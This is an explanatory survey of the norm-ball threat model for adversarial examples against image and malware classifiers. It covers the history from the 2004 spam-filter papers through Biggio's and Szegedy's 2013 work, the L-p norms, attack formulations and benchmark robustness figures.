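# The norm-ball threat model of adversarial examples: its origins in 2013, its assumptions and the evidence on them

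## What the norm-ball threat model is

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known kind is a photograph whose pixels someone has altered, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a model mislabels it after labelling the original correctly. Research on defences grew rapidly after two publications in 2013. *Is Certifying l_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the literature on adversarial robustness would pass 8,000 papers by 2024.

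Most defence papers assume the same kind of attacker, who receives an ordinary test image, may change it by at most a fixed distance, and succeeds if the model then gives a wrong label. A norm is a measure of length, and a ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre, hence "norm ball". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found the norm-ball rules in well over fifty papers, many of which never stated them, and doubted that the rules describe any real attacker. Researchers still disagree about whether robustness inside the ball is the right goal.

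### Images, losses and gradients

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Papers therefore often contain fractions such as 8/255, which means eight brightness steps.

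The classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's internal parameters, its weights, to reduce a quantity called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

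An attacker wants the loss to be large. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each value in the image, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Anyone who has the weights can compute these slopes with the same procedure that training uses, and so can tell whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss. The changed image minus the original is the perturbation, written δ.

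### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Take a grey image with only two pixels, of brightness 0.50 and 0.20, and suppose that an attacker changes them to 0.53 and 0.16. The perturbation is (0.03, −0.04). Its size depends on the norm:

- L0 counts the values that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.07.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04²: 0.05.
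- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

The budget ε is the size of the largest change the attacker may make. For an image with two pixels, the allowed region around the original is a square under L∞, a disc under L2, and a diamond under L1. Under L0 with a budget of 1, it is a cross, because the attacker may change either pixel to any value but not both.

The choice of norm also decides what a good attack looks like. Suppose the slopes at the original image are 2 for the left pixel and −1 for the right, and the budget is 0.03. Under L∞ the attacker moves both pixels by the full 0.03, each in the direction that raises the loss, and gains about 0.09. Under L2 the best move splits the budget in proportion to the slopes, roughly (0.027, −0.013), for a gain of 0.067. Under L1 the attacker spends everything on the steeper pixel and gains 0.06. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,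 gives the general rule:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For L∞, q is 1, so the gain is the budget times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. With 3,072 values instead of two, that sum can be large even when every slope is modest, so changing each value by a few brightness steps can change the loss a lot.

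The rule treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only near the original image. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and move the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the ball. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD.

### The game and its score

The standard game runs as follows. The defender trains a classifier and fixes it. A test image x with true label y comes at random from the same source as the training data. The attacker, who has the classifier in hand, looks for the perturbation that solves

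$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where θ stands for the weights. If the classifier gives x + δ any label other than y, the attacker wins that round. A defender can also train for this game directly, by choosing the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole contest as one nested problem:

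$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Since the budget includes a perturbation of zero, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is an average, over the test images, of the worst case around each one, so it doesn't guarantee anything about images far from the data.

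Robust accuracy is also easy to confuse with stability. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the prediction is correct and stays the same throughout the ball. Local robustness, in the definition Mangal and colleagues use, requires only that the prediction stay the same. A classifier that labels every image "cat" meets that requirement but gets only 10% of CIFAR-10 right.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the score exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, this makes it infeasible for large models, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The attacks may miss an error somewhere in an image's ball, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes a prediction, give a lower bound,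 though often a loose one.

Croce and colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, on this basis. It scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists a lower figure if someone finds a better attack. As of April 2026, the last model in its table for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The first had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness: the second-ranked model scored 75.28% under it, ahead of the leader, but only 73.10% under another attack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a model outside the table that did slightly better than the leader on both measures, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

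### Why a robustness figure needs its norm and budget

Wu and colleagues also report 86.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5. The gap between 75% and 86% is little evidence of the quality of the defences, because the attacker is limited by a different norm and budget. The same applies to averages over many models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the leaderboard's entries and got 53.44% for 98 models at L∞ 8/255, against 76.36% for 20 models at L2 0.5.

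Neither the L∞ ball nor the L2 ball contains the other. The attacker's largest move in the L∞ ball changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 each. The L2 length of that move is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. In the L2 ball, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which is half its range and about sixteen times the L∞ limit. A proof of robustness in one ball therefore leaves part of the other uncovered.

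Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, tested one model under three common budgets, none of which contains another. They had trained the model against L∞ attacks only, and its clean accuracy was 83.7%. The middle columns below are calculated for inputs with 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Greatest L2 length | Greatest L1 length | Robust accuracy |
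|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 48.1% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 59.8% |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | 7.7% |

Anyone who called this model "robust" without further detail could mean 59.8% or 7.7%.

L∞ and L2 balls of equal volume overlap less as the number of values grows, so two-dimensional drawings make them look more alike than they are. In two dimensions, the balls are a square and a disc, which overlap almost entirely. With 3,072 values, a random point in the L∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255 has an L2 length of about 32ε, or 1.00, because the square of each change averages ε²/3. An L2 ball of the same volume has a radius of only about 0.84, so nearly all of the L∞ ball lies outside it. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) puts the overlap at no more than e^−29.76 of the volume, roughly one part in eight trillion.

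Attackers do not pick points at random, so volume alone tells us little about real attacks. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) measured where attacks on CIFAR-10 models end up. Attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.031 had an average L2 length of 1.40 against an undefended model and 1.64 against one trained on L2 attacks, which is close to the corner of the L∞ ball. When they ran L2 attacks of length 0.83, the largest single change averaged 0.075 against an undefended model and 0.200 against a model trained on L∞ attacks, more than six times the budget used in its training.

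Araujo and colleagues conclude from this that a defence built for one norm protects poorly against attacks in another. That seems too strong as a general rule. The model in the table never trained on L2 attacks but still scored 59.8% at L2 0.5, where an undefended model would score close to zero. Its score did collapse against L1 attacks. Researchers have to measure how much protection carries over for each pair of norms and budgets, because the geometry shows only that they can't assume it will.

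Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an L∞ attack of size 0.1 that fools it may be informative but does not refute the claim.

### What the rules assume

A robust accuracy figure is meaningful under these rules whether or not the rules resemble anything outside the laboratory. Six assumptions connect the two.

1. The starting point is a random test image. The attacker does not get to choose a convenient one, or to make an image from scratch.
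2. The permitted changes are exactly those in the ball. Every perturbation within the budget is available, however strange, and nothing beyond it is. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person and, for most images, a large one in any of these norms. The rules forbid it.
3. The true label is the same everywhere in the ball. This is label constancy, and without it the score would punish a model for noticing that a picture had really changed. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets from earlier literature, chosen so that the label should stay put.
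4. The attacker knows the model and moves last. Researchers call an attacker with full knowledge of the weights and the defence white-box, and one who can at most send inputs and see outputs black-box. The order of moves matters as much as the knowledge. If the attacker had to commit to a method first, the defender could collect samples of its output and train on them.
5. The attacker writes pixel values directly into the classifier's input, with no camera, printer or file format in between. Carlini and colleagues call this assumption common and often implicit.
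6. Any wrong label counts as success. Mistaking a cat for a dog costs the defender as much as mistaking it for a truck. In malware detection, by contrast, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

Some of these assumptions restrict the attacker, who gets a random starting point and a tight budget. Others give the attacker full knowledge of the model and control over every pixel value, which is more than many attackers would have. Mangal and colleagues, who defend the threat model, summarise the standing complaint as the claim that it is both too weak and too strong.

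### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means a small perturbation of a correctly classified input that changes the model's answer. Definitions of this sense vary a little. Zhao counts any point in the ball that the model gets wrong, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original correctly. In the broad sense, which Gilmer and colleagues take from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

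The broad sense depends on who made the input and why, while the narrow sense depends only on where the input lies, so a point can qualify without anyone having put it there. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of image spam, an advertisement that a spammer draws from scratch to get past a filter. It is an adversarial example in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, because there was no original image to perturb. From here on, "adversarial example" has the broad meaning unless the narrow sense is named.

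## The two discoveries of 2013

In 2013 two research groups independently used gradients to find inputs that fool classifiers. Battista Biggio's group at the University of Cagliari, with collaborators in Germany, wanted to know how easily an attacker could get a malicious file past a detector with a limited number of changes. Christian Szegedy of Google and his co-authors wanted to understand what neural networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. Both groups measured how far the changed input was from the original. For Biggio's group, this distance represented the burden of the changes on the attacker, an idea that came from earlier work on spam.

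### Distance as cost in spam filtering

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer's cost of turning message x into message x′ is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost alteration that the filter accepts, and makes it only if it costs less than the spammer gains from getting the message through. Dalvi and colleagues called the result the "minimum cost camouflage". It is the nearest message on the other side of the filter's boundary, with distance measured by cost. The limit on the spammer is commercial, since an advertisement rewritten too heavily no longer sells anything.

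They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence each word gives for or against spam. The spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one for each word added, so the spammer could add about 20 words. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their original form, all 481 after the spammer added words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

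Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipated the word-adding strategy, and it missed only 93 spam messages. The improvement is impressive, but the defender had an easier task than in the norm-ball threat model, where the attacker moves last. The filter's designers knew the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the old one.

The spammer in this game also knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. Their attacker has an ideal message xᵃ, the one with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

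$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|.$$

This is an L1 distance with a separate multiplier for each feature. If every multiplier is one and the features record which words are present, the distance counts the words the spammer has added or removed. Against a linear filter with continuous features, the smallest successful attack by this distance changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to multiplier. An L1 attacker puts the whole perturbation into the image pixel with the steepest gradient for the same reason.

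Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked them using a list of 23,000 English words. The median attack changed 23 words to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past maximum entropy. More than half the attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of changes. The median number of queries was 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, but fell to 23,000 and 9,000 with a list of 1,000 random words. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first useful word, which made up 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy.

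*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how spammers perturbed images to evade real filters. In 2006 spammers began to put their text into pictures. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the pictures to defeat that software. The noise could be as visible as the spammers liked, provided people could still read the advertisement.

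### Training against the worst case

A separate line of work began with defence and used robust optimisation, in which the designer specifies a set of possible disturbances and chooses the parameters that perform best under the worst of them. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers against an adversary who could set up to K features of each example to zero. They were motivated by spam, but also by accidental faults such as dead pixels in a camera. They used an adversary partly to avoid guessing which features would disappear.

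One of their tests used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. When they allowed 50 deletions, the adversary erased the parts of a 5 that distinguish it from a 3, and made another digit look very much like a 7. It's not obvious that a classifier should keep giving such images their original label, so label constancy was already in doubt.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found that a very common training method was already a form of worst-case training. A linear support vector machine, or SVM, computes a weighted sum of the features and tries to keep the two classes well apart. Its usual training objective adds a penalty on the size of the weights w, which designers include to stop the model from fitting noise. Xu and colleagues proved that, if no linear boundary separates the training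 data perfectly, these two problems have the same solution:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^*\le c}\;\sum_i\big[1-y_i(\langle w,x_i-\delta_i\rangle+b)\big]_+$$

$$\min_{w,b}\;c\,\|w\|+\sum_i\big[1-y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b)\big]_+$$

Here b is a constant, y is the label (+1 or −1), and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The starred norm is the dual of the norm on the weights, so L∞ is paired with L1, and L2 with itself. A disturbance of size c can lower a linear score by at most c‖w‖, so the worst case raises the loss by exactly the amount of the penalty.

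The nested form is close to the one Mądry and colleagues wrote for neural networks in 2017. The important difference is that the budget c in Xu's problem covers the whole training set, so an adversary who uses it all on one example has nothing left for the others. Mądry and colleagues gave every image its own full ball, an approach Xu and colleagues had thought too conservative.

Xu and colleagues listed several reasons to want this kind of robustness, including that a vision system should give a consistent answer when an image changes slightly and that spammers manipulate their messages. Szegedy's group took up the first of these, and Biggio's group took up the second.

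### Biggio and colleagues: evasion under a cost limit

By 2013 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones were safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two members of the Cagliari group, traces the group's attack to a paper in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they had no rigorous explanation for this. The Cagliari group suspected that the strategy suited linear classifiers and that a better one would follow the gradient of the nonlinear detector's score. The group tested this idea in a paper co-authored with Šrndić and Laskov.

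Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* in 2013 and posted a preprint in 2017. The paper starts with a three-part model of the attacker.

The attacker wants a malicious sample to be classified as legitimate. The detector computes a score g(x) and raises an alarm when the score is positive. An attacker could stop once the score falls just below zero, but the defender could then block the attack by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker pushes the score as low as possible.

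An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained weights, and the classifier's answers to queries. "Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" studies two cases. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained model. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the model nor its training data. The attacker then collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier, and attacks the substitute.

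The attacker's capability is the maximum distance, d_max, allowed between the changed sample x and the original x₀. The distance measure depends on the application because it should reflect the attacker's effort. Biggio and colleagues increase d_max step by step and plot how often the detector fails.

Simply minimising the score under this limit can go wrong. Following the gradient may lead to a region that contains no real data, where the score is flat or arbitrary. An attacker with a substitute classifier has a further problem there, because the substitute has seen no data that would make it agree with the real one. So Biggio and colleagues add a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples:

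$$\min_x\;\hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{legitimate}}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max}.$$

The function ĝ is the detector's score or the attacker's estimate of it. The sum estimates how densely legitimate samples x_i lie around x. The function k shrinks as x moves away from a sample, h sets how quickly it shrinks, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about density compared with the score. Biggio and colleagues solved this problem with projected gradient descent, which later became the standard attack in the norm-ball game.

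The digit example shows what the density term does. The attack targeted a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The changes to the image could total at most 5,000 grey levels, summed over all pixels, which is an L1 budget of 5000/255 (about 19.6) when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. With λ at 0, the attacked 3 looked only faintly like a 7, but the SVM reliably classified it as a 7. With λ at 10, the attacked image was visibly a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

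A budget of 19.6 is large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest MNIST images of different classes, leaving out the digit 1, and found a 7 and a 9 only 19.9 apart in L1. An attacker with this budget could therefore change that 7 almost completely into that 9. Biggio and colleagues did not need the attacked image to remain a clear 3, because they were illustrating an attack and made no claim about what people would see.

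The main experiment by Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts, by at most 50 keywords in total. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

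Five to ten added keywords were enough to evade linear SVMs almost every time. The attack added the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next. Nonlinear SVMs took more changes to evade. Attacks on neural networks with a single small hidden layer often failed because the networks' score was nearly flat far from the boundary, which left gradient descent with no slope to follow. This made the networks seem much more robust than either kind of SVM, but the attacks worked far better once the density term supplied a direction. Goodfellow calls this problem gradient masking, in which a defence hides the useful gradient without moving the boundary.

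In the limited-knowledge case, the attacker trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on, using the real detector's outputs as labels. Without the density term, attacks on the substitute fooled the real detector only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. This is early evidence of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, although both models used the same type of algorithm.

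These experiments altered lists of keyword counts rather than the files themselves. Biggio and colleagues explain how an attacker could produce files with matching counts, for instance by inserting comments or extra pages, so extending the attack to real files looks fairly easy for this detector. They acknowledge that it would be harder for detectors with more complicated features.

### Szegedy and colleagues: the smallest change that alters the answer

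*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a December 2013 preprint by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, starts from a different problem, how to interpret a neural network. Researchers often tried to understand a network by finding the images that most strongly activate a single unit. The first half of the paper shows that random combinations of units give images that look just as meaningful. The second half examines how stable the network's outputs are. None of the paper's 13 references comes from the security literature.

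People hoped that deep networks could generalise far from their training data, for example to a familiar object from a new viewpoint. This hope assumed that the networks at least behaved well close to the data. For an image x and a small enough radius ε, a network should give the correct class a high probability on every input x + r with ‖r‖ < ε, since tiny changes to a picture do not normally change what it shows. This argument includes both the ball around an image and the assumption of label constancy, as a description of how a good network ought to behave.

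To test it, Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest perturbation r that would make the network f answer l:

$$\min_r\;\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps each of the m pixel values in its legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they replaced the strict requirement on the label with a penalty:

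$$\min_r\;c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability, and the constant c sets how heavily distance is penalised. If c is very high, it is best to leave the image unchanged. If c is very low, the network gives the wrong label but the perturbation may be needlessly long. They searched over c for a short perturbation that still made the network output l. For each value of c they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The result would be exact for a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the distances they report are upper bounds on the minimum.

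The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label a range of ordinary photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps out of 255.

They gave more detailed figures for MNIST. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. The last column below converts this to L2 length by multiplying it by √784, or 28, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

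| Model | Test error | Average distortion per pixel | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Linear classifier on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

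A change of length 1.6 was enough, on average, to fool the smaller network. For comparison, the two closest MNIST digits of different classes that Goodfellow found, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. The MNIST perturbations were therefore short but not tiny, and the claim that people can hardly see the change is much better supported for the AlexNet photographs.

The table in Szegedy and colleagues' paper suggests that depth is not the cause, although they presented the result as a failure of deep networks. The linear classifier with a weak penalty on its weights is about as easy to fool as the network with two hidden layers. A stronger penalty makes this classifier harder to fool, as the equivalence that Xu and colleagues proved would suggest, but also nearly triples its test error.

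Random noise caused far fewer errors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is longer than the perturbations that fooled either network, caused no errors on the training images. At 0.3, the smaller network misclassified 5% of them and the larger 4.3%. At 1, the digits were barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Random noise is less effective partly because a random direction in 784 dimensions typically has only about 1/28 of its length along the gradient. For a linear model, random noise therefore has to be roughly 28 times as long as the best perturbation to change the score by as much.

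Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability. The examples would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they didn't know how often such examples occur. Researchers later tested the idea.

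### Transfer across models and training sets

To test whether the perturbations were specific to one training run, Szegedy and colleagues fed the perturbed training images made for each MNIST model to all the others. Images made for the larger network caused 20.3% errors in the smaller one, and images made for the smaller network caused 6.6% errors in the larger. Images made for the linear classifier with the strong penalty caused 48.1% errors in the smaller network, but those perturbations were more than twice as long.

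They then split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Test images perturbed to fool a network trained on one half produced an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same size produced 2.4%, so the effect was small. When they increased the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

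The strong evidence for transfer thus comes from perturbations that are longer than needed to fool the model they were made for. This makes sense because the shortest successful perturbation only just crosses that model's boundary, and another model's boundary is unlikely to lie in exactly the same place. Biggio and colleagues had a similar reason for pushing the score as low as possible.

Szegedy and colleagues took transfer as a sign that the networks share blind spots, and they wanted to use the adversarial examples to train better networks. They did not propose exploiting transfer against a real system. By continually mixing new adversarial examples into the training data, they got a small MNIST network below 1.2% test error, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting. This worked only when they perturbed the outputs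 of each layer as well as the images.

They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers multiply to about 790,000. A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but they pointed out that a small enough bound would rule them out, and later robustness certificates rest on the same principle.

### One problem turned inside out

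Biggio and colleagues fixed the distance and minimised the score, while Szegedy and colleagues fixed the label and minimised the distance. The mathematical difference is slight, because anyone who can solve one problem for every setting can solve the other. The two groups differed more in why they measured distance.

In the malware example, d_max represents a limit on the attacker's effort. It isn't needed to keep the true label constant, because the attacker can only add harmless material, and a malicious PDF remains malicious with 50 extra keywords or 500. Szegedy's experiments don't include an attacker whose effort is limited. The perturbation has to be small there because a large one might turn the picture into something else, and the network would then be right to change its answer.

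The norm-ball game has the same form as Biggio's problem, but its justification for the distance is Szegedy's, that nearby pictures show the same thing. Neither paper has both parts. Szegedy and colleagues did not set a fixed budget, which was introduced the following year with the fast gradient sign method, and Biggio and colleagues never claimed that changes to a digit within their limit preserved its label.

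Biggio and Roli think the field took the wrong lesson from Szegedy's paper. In their view, the smallest successful perturbation measures how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there and will use whatever changes are feasible to fool the model with high confidence. They recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the attack, as the 2013 paper on evasion did. Their argument is a good reason not to report only average minimum distances. It applies less to the norm-ball game, where the attacker uses the full budget, but it is still a reason to test at more than one value of ε.

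### Who was first

Biggio and Roli say that the many papers dating the subject from Szegedy's work are mistaken. They trace it back to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, and mention earlier work on fooling fingerprint readers with fake fingers. Their chronology also includes a 2006 paper in which Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on machine learning, and a 2007 workshop on the subject at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because they count from peer-reviewed publication, they date Szegedy's paper to 2014, which makes the gap between the two discoveries look wider than it was.

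Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, calls the discoveries concurrent. He acknowledges that Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 and Szegedy's preprint late in the year, but says his first written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The e-mail is evidence that Szegedy's group did not take the idea from Biggio's paper. Biggio and Roli also accept that the two groups found the effect in parallel and from different premises.

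Some of the narrower claims are harder to settle. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing that adversarial examples transfer between models, while Biggio and Roli say their own group ran the first experiment on transfer. Biggio's group published first but used substitute models of the same type as the target, whereas Szegedy's group tested transfer across different architectures. Biggio and Roli also say that their group's 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the digit example printed in it attacks a linear SVM, and its nonlinear targets were PDF detectors.

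Szegedy's paper nevertheless attracted far more attention. Goodfellow's explanation is that until about 2013 image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that nobody found a contrived one interesting. Once they began to match people on standard tests, it was startling that an invisible change could make them fail, and more surprising than a spammer getting past a spam filter.

The term "adversarial examples" also came from Szegedy's paper. Goodfellow says that he coined it while helping to write the paper, and that he and his co-authors used it for small perturbations of clean images. He now prefers the broad sense, which also covers the padded advertisements that Dalvi and colleagues sent past their filter in 2004.

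## How a measured distance became a fixed budget, 2014 to 2018

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues measured how far they had to move an image before a network changed its answer. By 2018 most researchers who built defences chose the distance in advance and counted the images that a model still classified correctly. The change began with a faster attack. Szegedy and colleagues had to solve a slow optimisation problem several times for each image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this with a single step whose size the attacker picks beforehand. They also gave a reason to measure that step in the L∞ norm.

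### The argument from sensor precision

Image files that store brightness in 8 bits can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier shouldn't respond to differences that small. They expected it to give the same answer, for well-separated classes, under any perturbation with an L∞ norm below ε, where ε is small enough to be discarded by the camera or file format. The argument leads to L∞ because precision limits each value separately. An attacker limited only in L2 norm could put the whole perturbation into one pixel, making a change large enough for a camera to record.

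The argument does not depend on human eyesight, but it justifies only a very small budget. Rounding removes any change of less than half a brightness step, so the argument covers almost no perturbation that an attacker could save in an image file. Goodfellow and colleagues stayed close to this limit in their best-known example, where they attacked the image classifier GoogLeNet by changing each pixel value by one brightness step.

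On MNIST, however, they used ε = 0.25, about 64 brightness steps. They argued in a footnote that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should cope with a change of 0.25 in either direction, and that people can easily read the altered digits. This argument is based on what MNIST images look like, not on the precision of a sensor.

### Why many small changes add up

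Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that their perturbed images came from tiny pockets scattered through the input space, and other early explanations were based on the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

A linear model's score is the weighted sum w·x, and a perturbation η changes it by w·η. As in the two-pixel example, an attacker with an L∞ budget does best to move every value by the full ε in the direction its weight favours. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, this comes to

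$$3072\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose that the attacker tosses a coin to choose the direction for each value. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017.$$

The two perturbations are equally large in every norm, but the aligned one has about 55 times the effect.

The growth with n doesn't prove that a linear model is easy to fool, because the score of the original image is also a sum of n terms. Suppose that each value differs from mid-grey by 0.25. If all these differences match the signs of the weights, they contribute 7.7 to the score, and the attacker's 0.96 makes little difference. If they are unrelated to the signs, they contribute about 0.14, and the attacker easily reverses the decision. So the explanation also requires natural images to align poorly with the weights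 of trained models. Goodfellow and colleagues describe something like this as "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds only to the signal that best matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. Their linear model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. The aligned perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%, although a person would not connect the perturbation with 3s or 7s.

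They extended the argument to deep networks by pointing out that designers deliberately build these networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. They also moved a digit steadily along the attack direction and plotted the network's scores. The plot consisted of long straight stretches, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of distances, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

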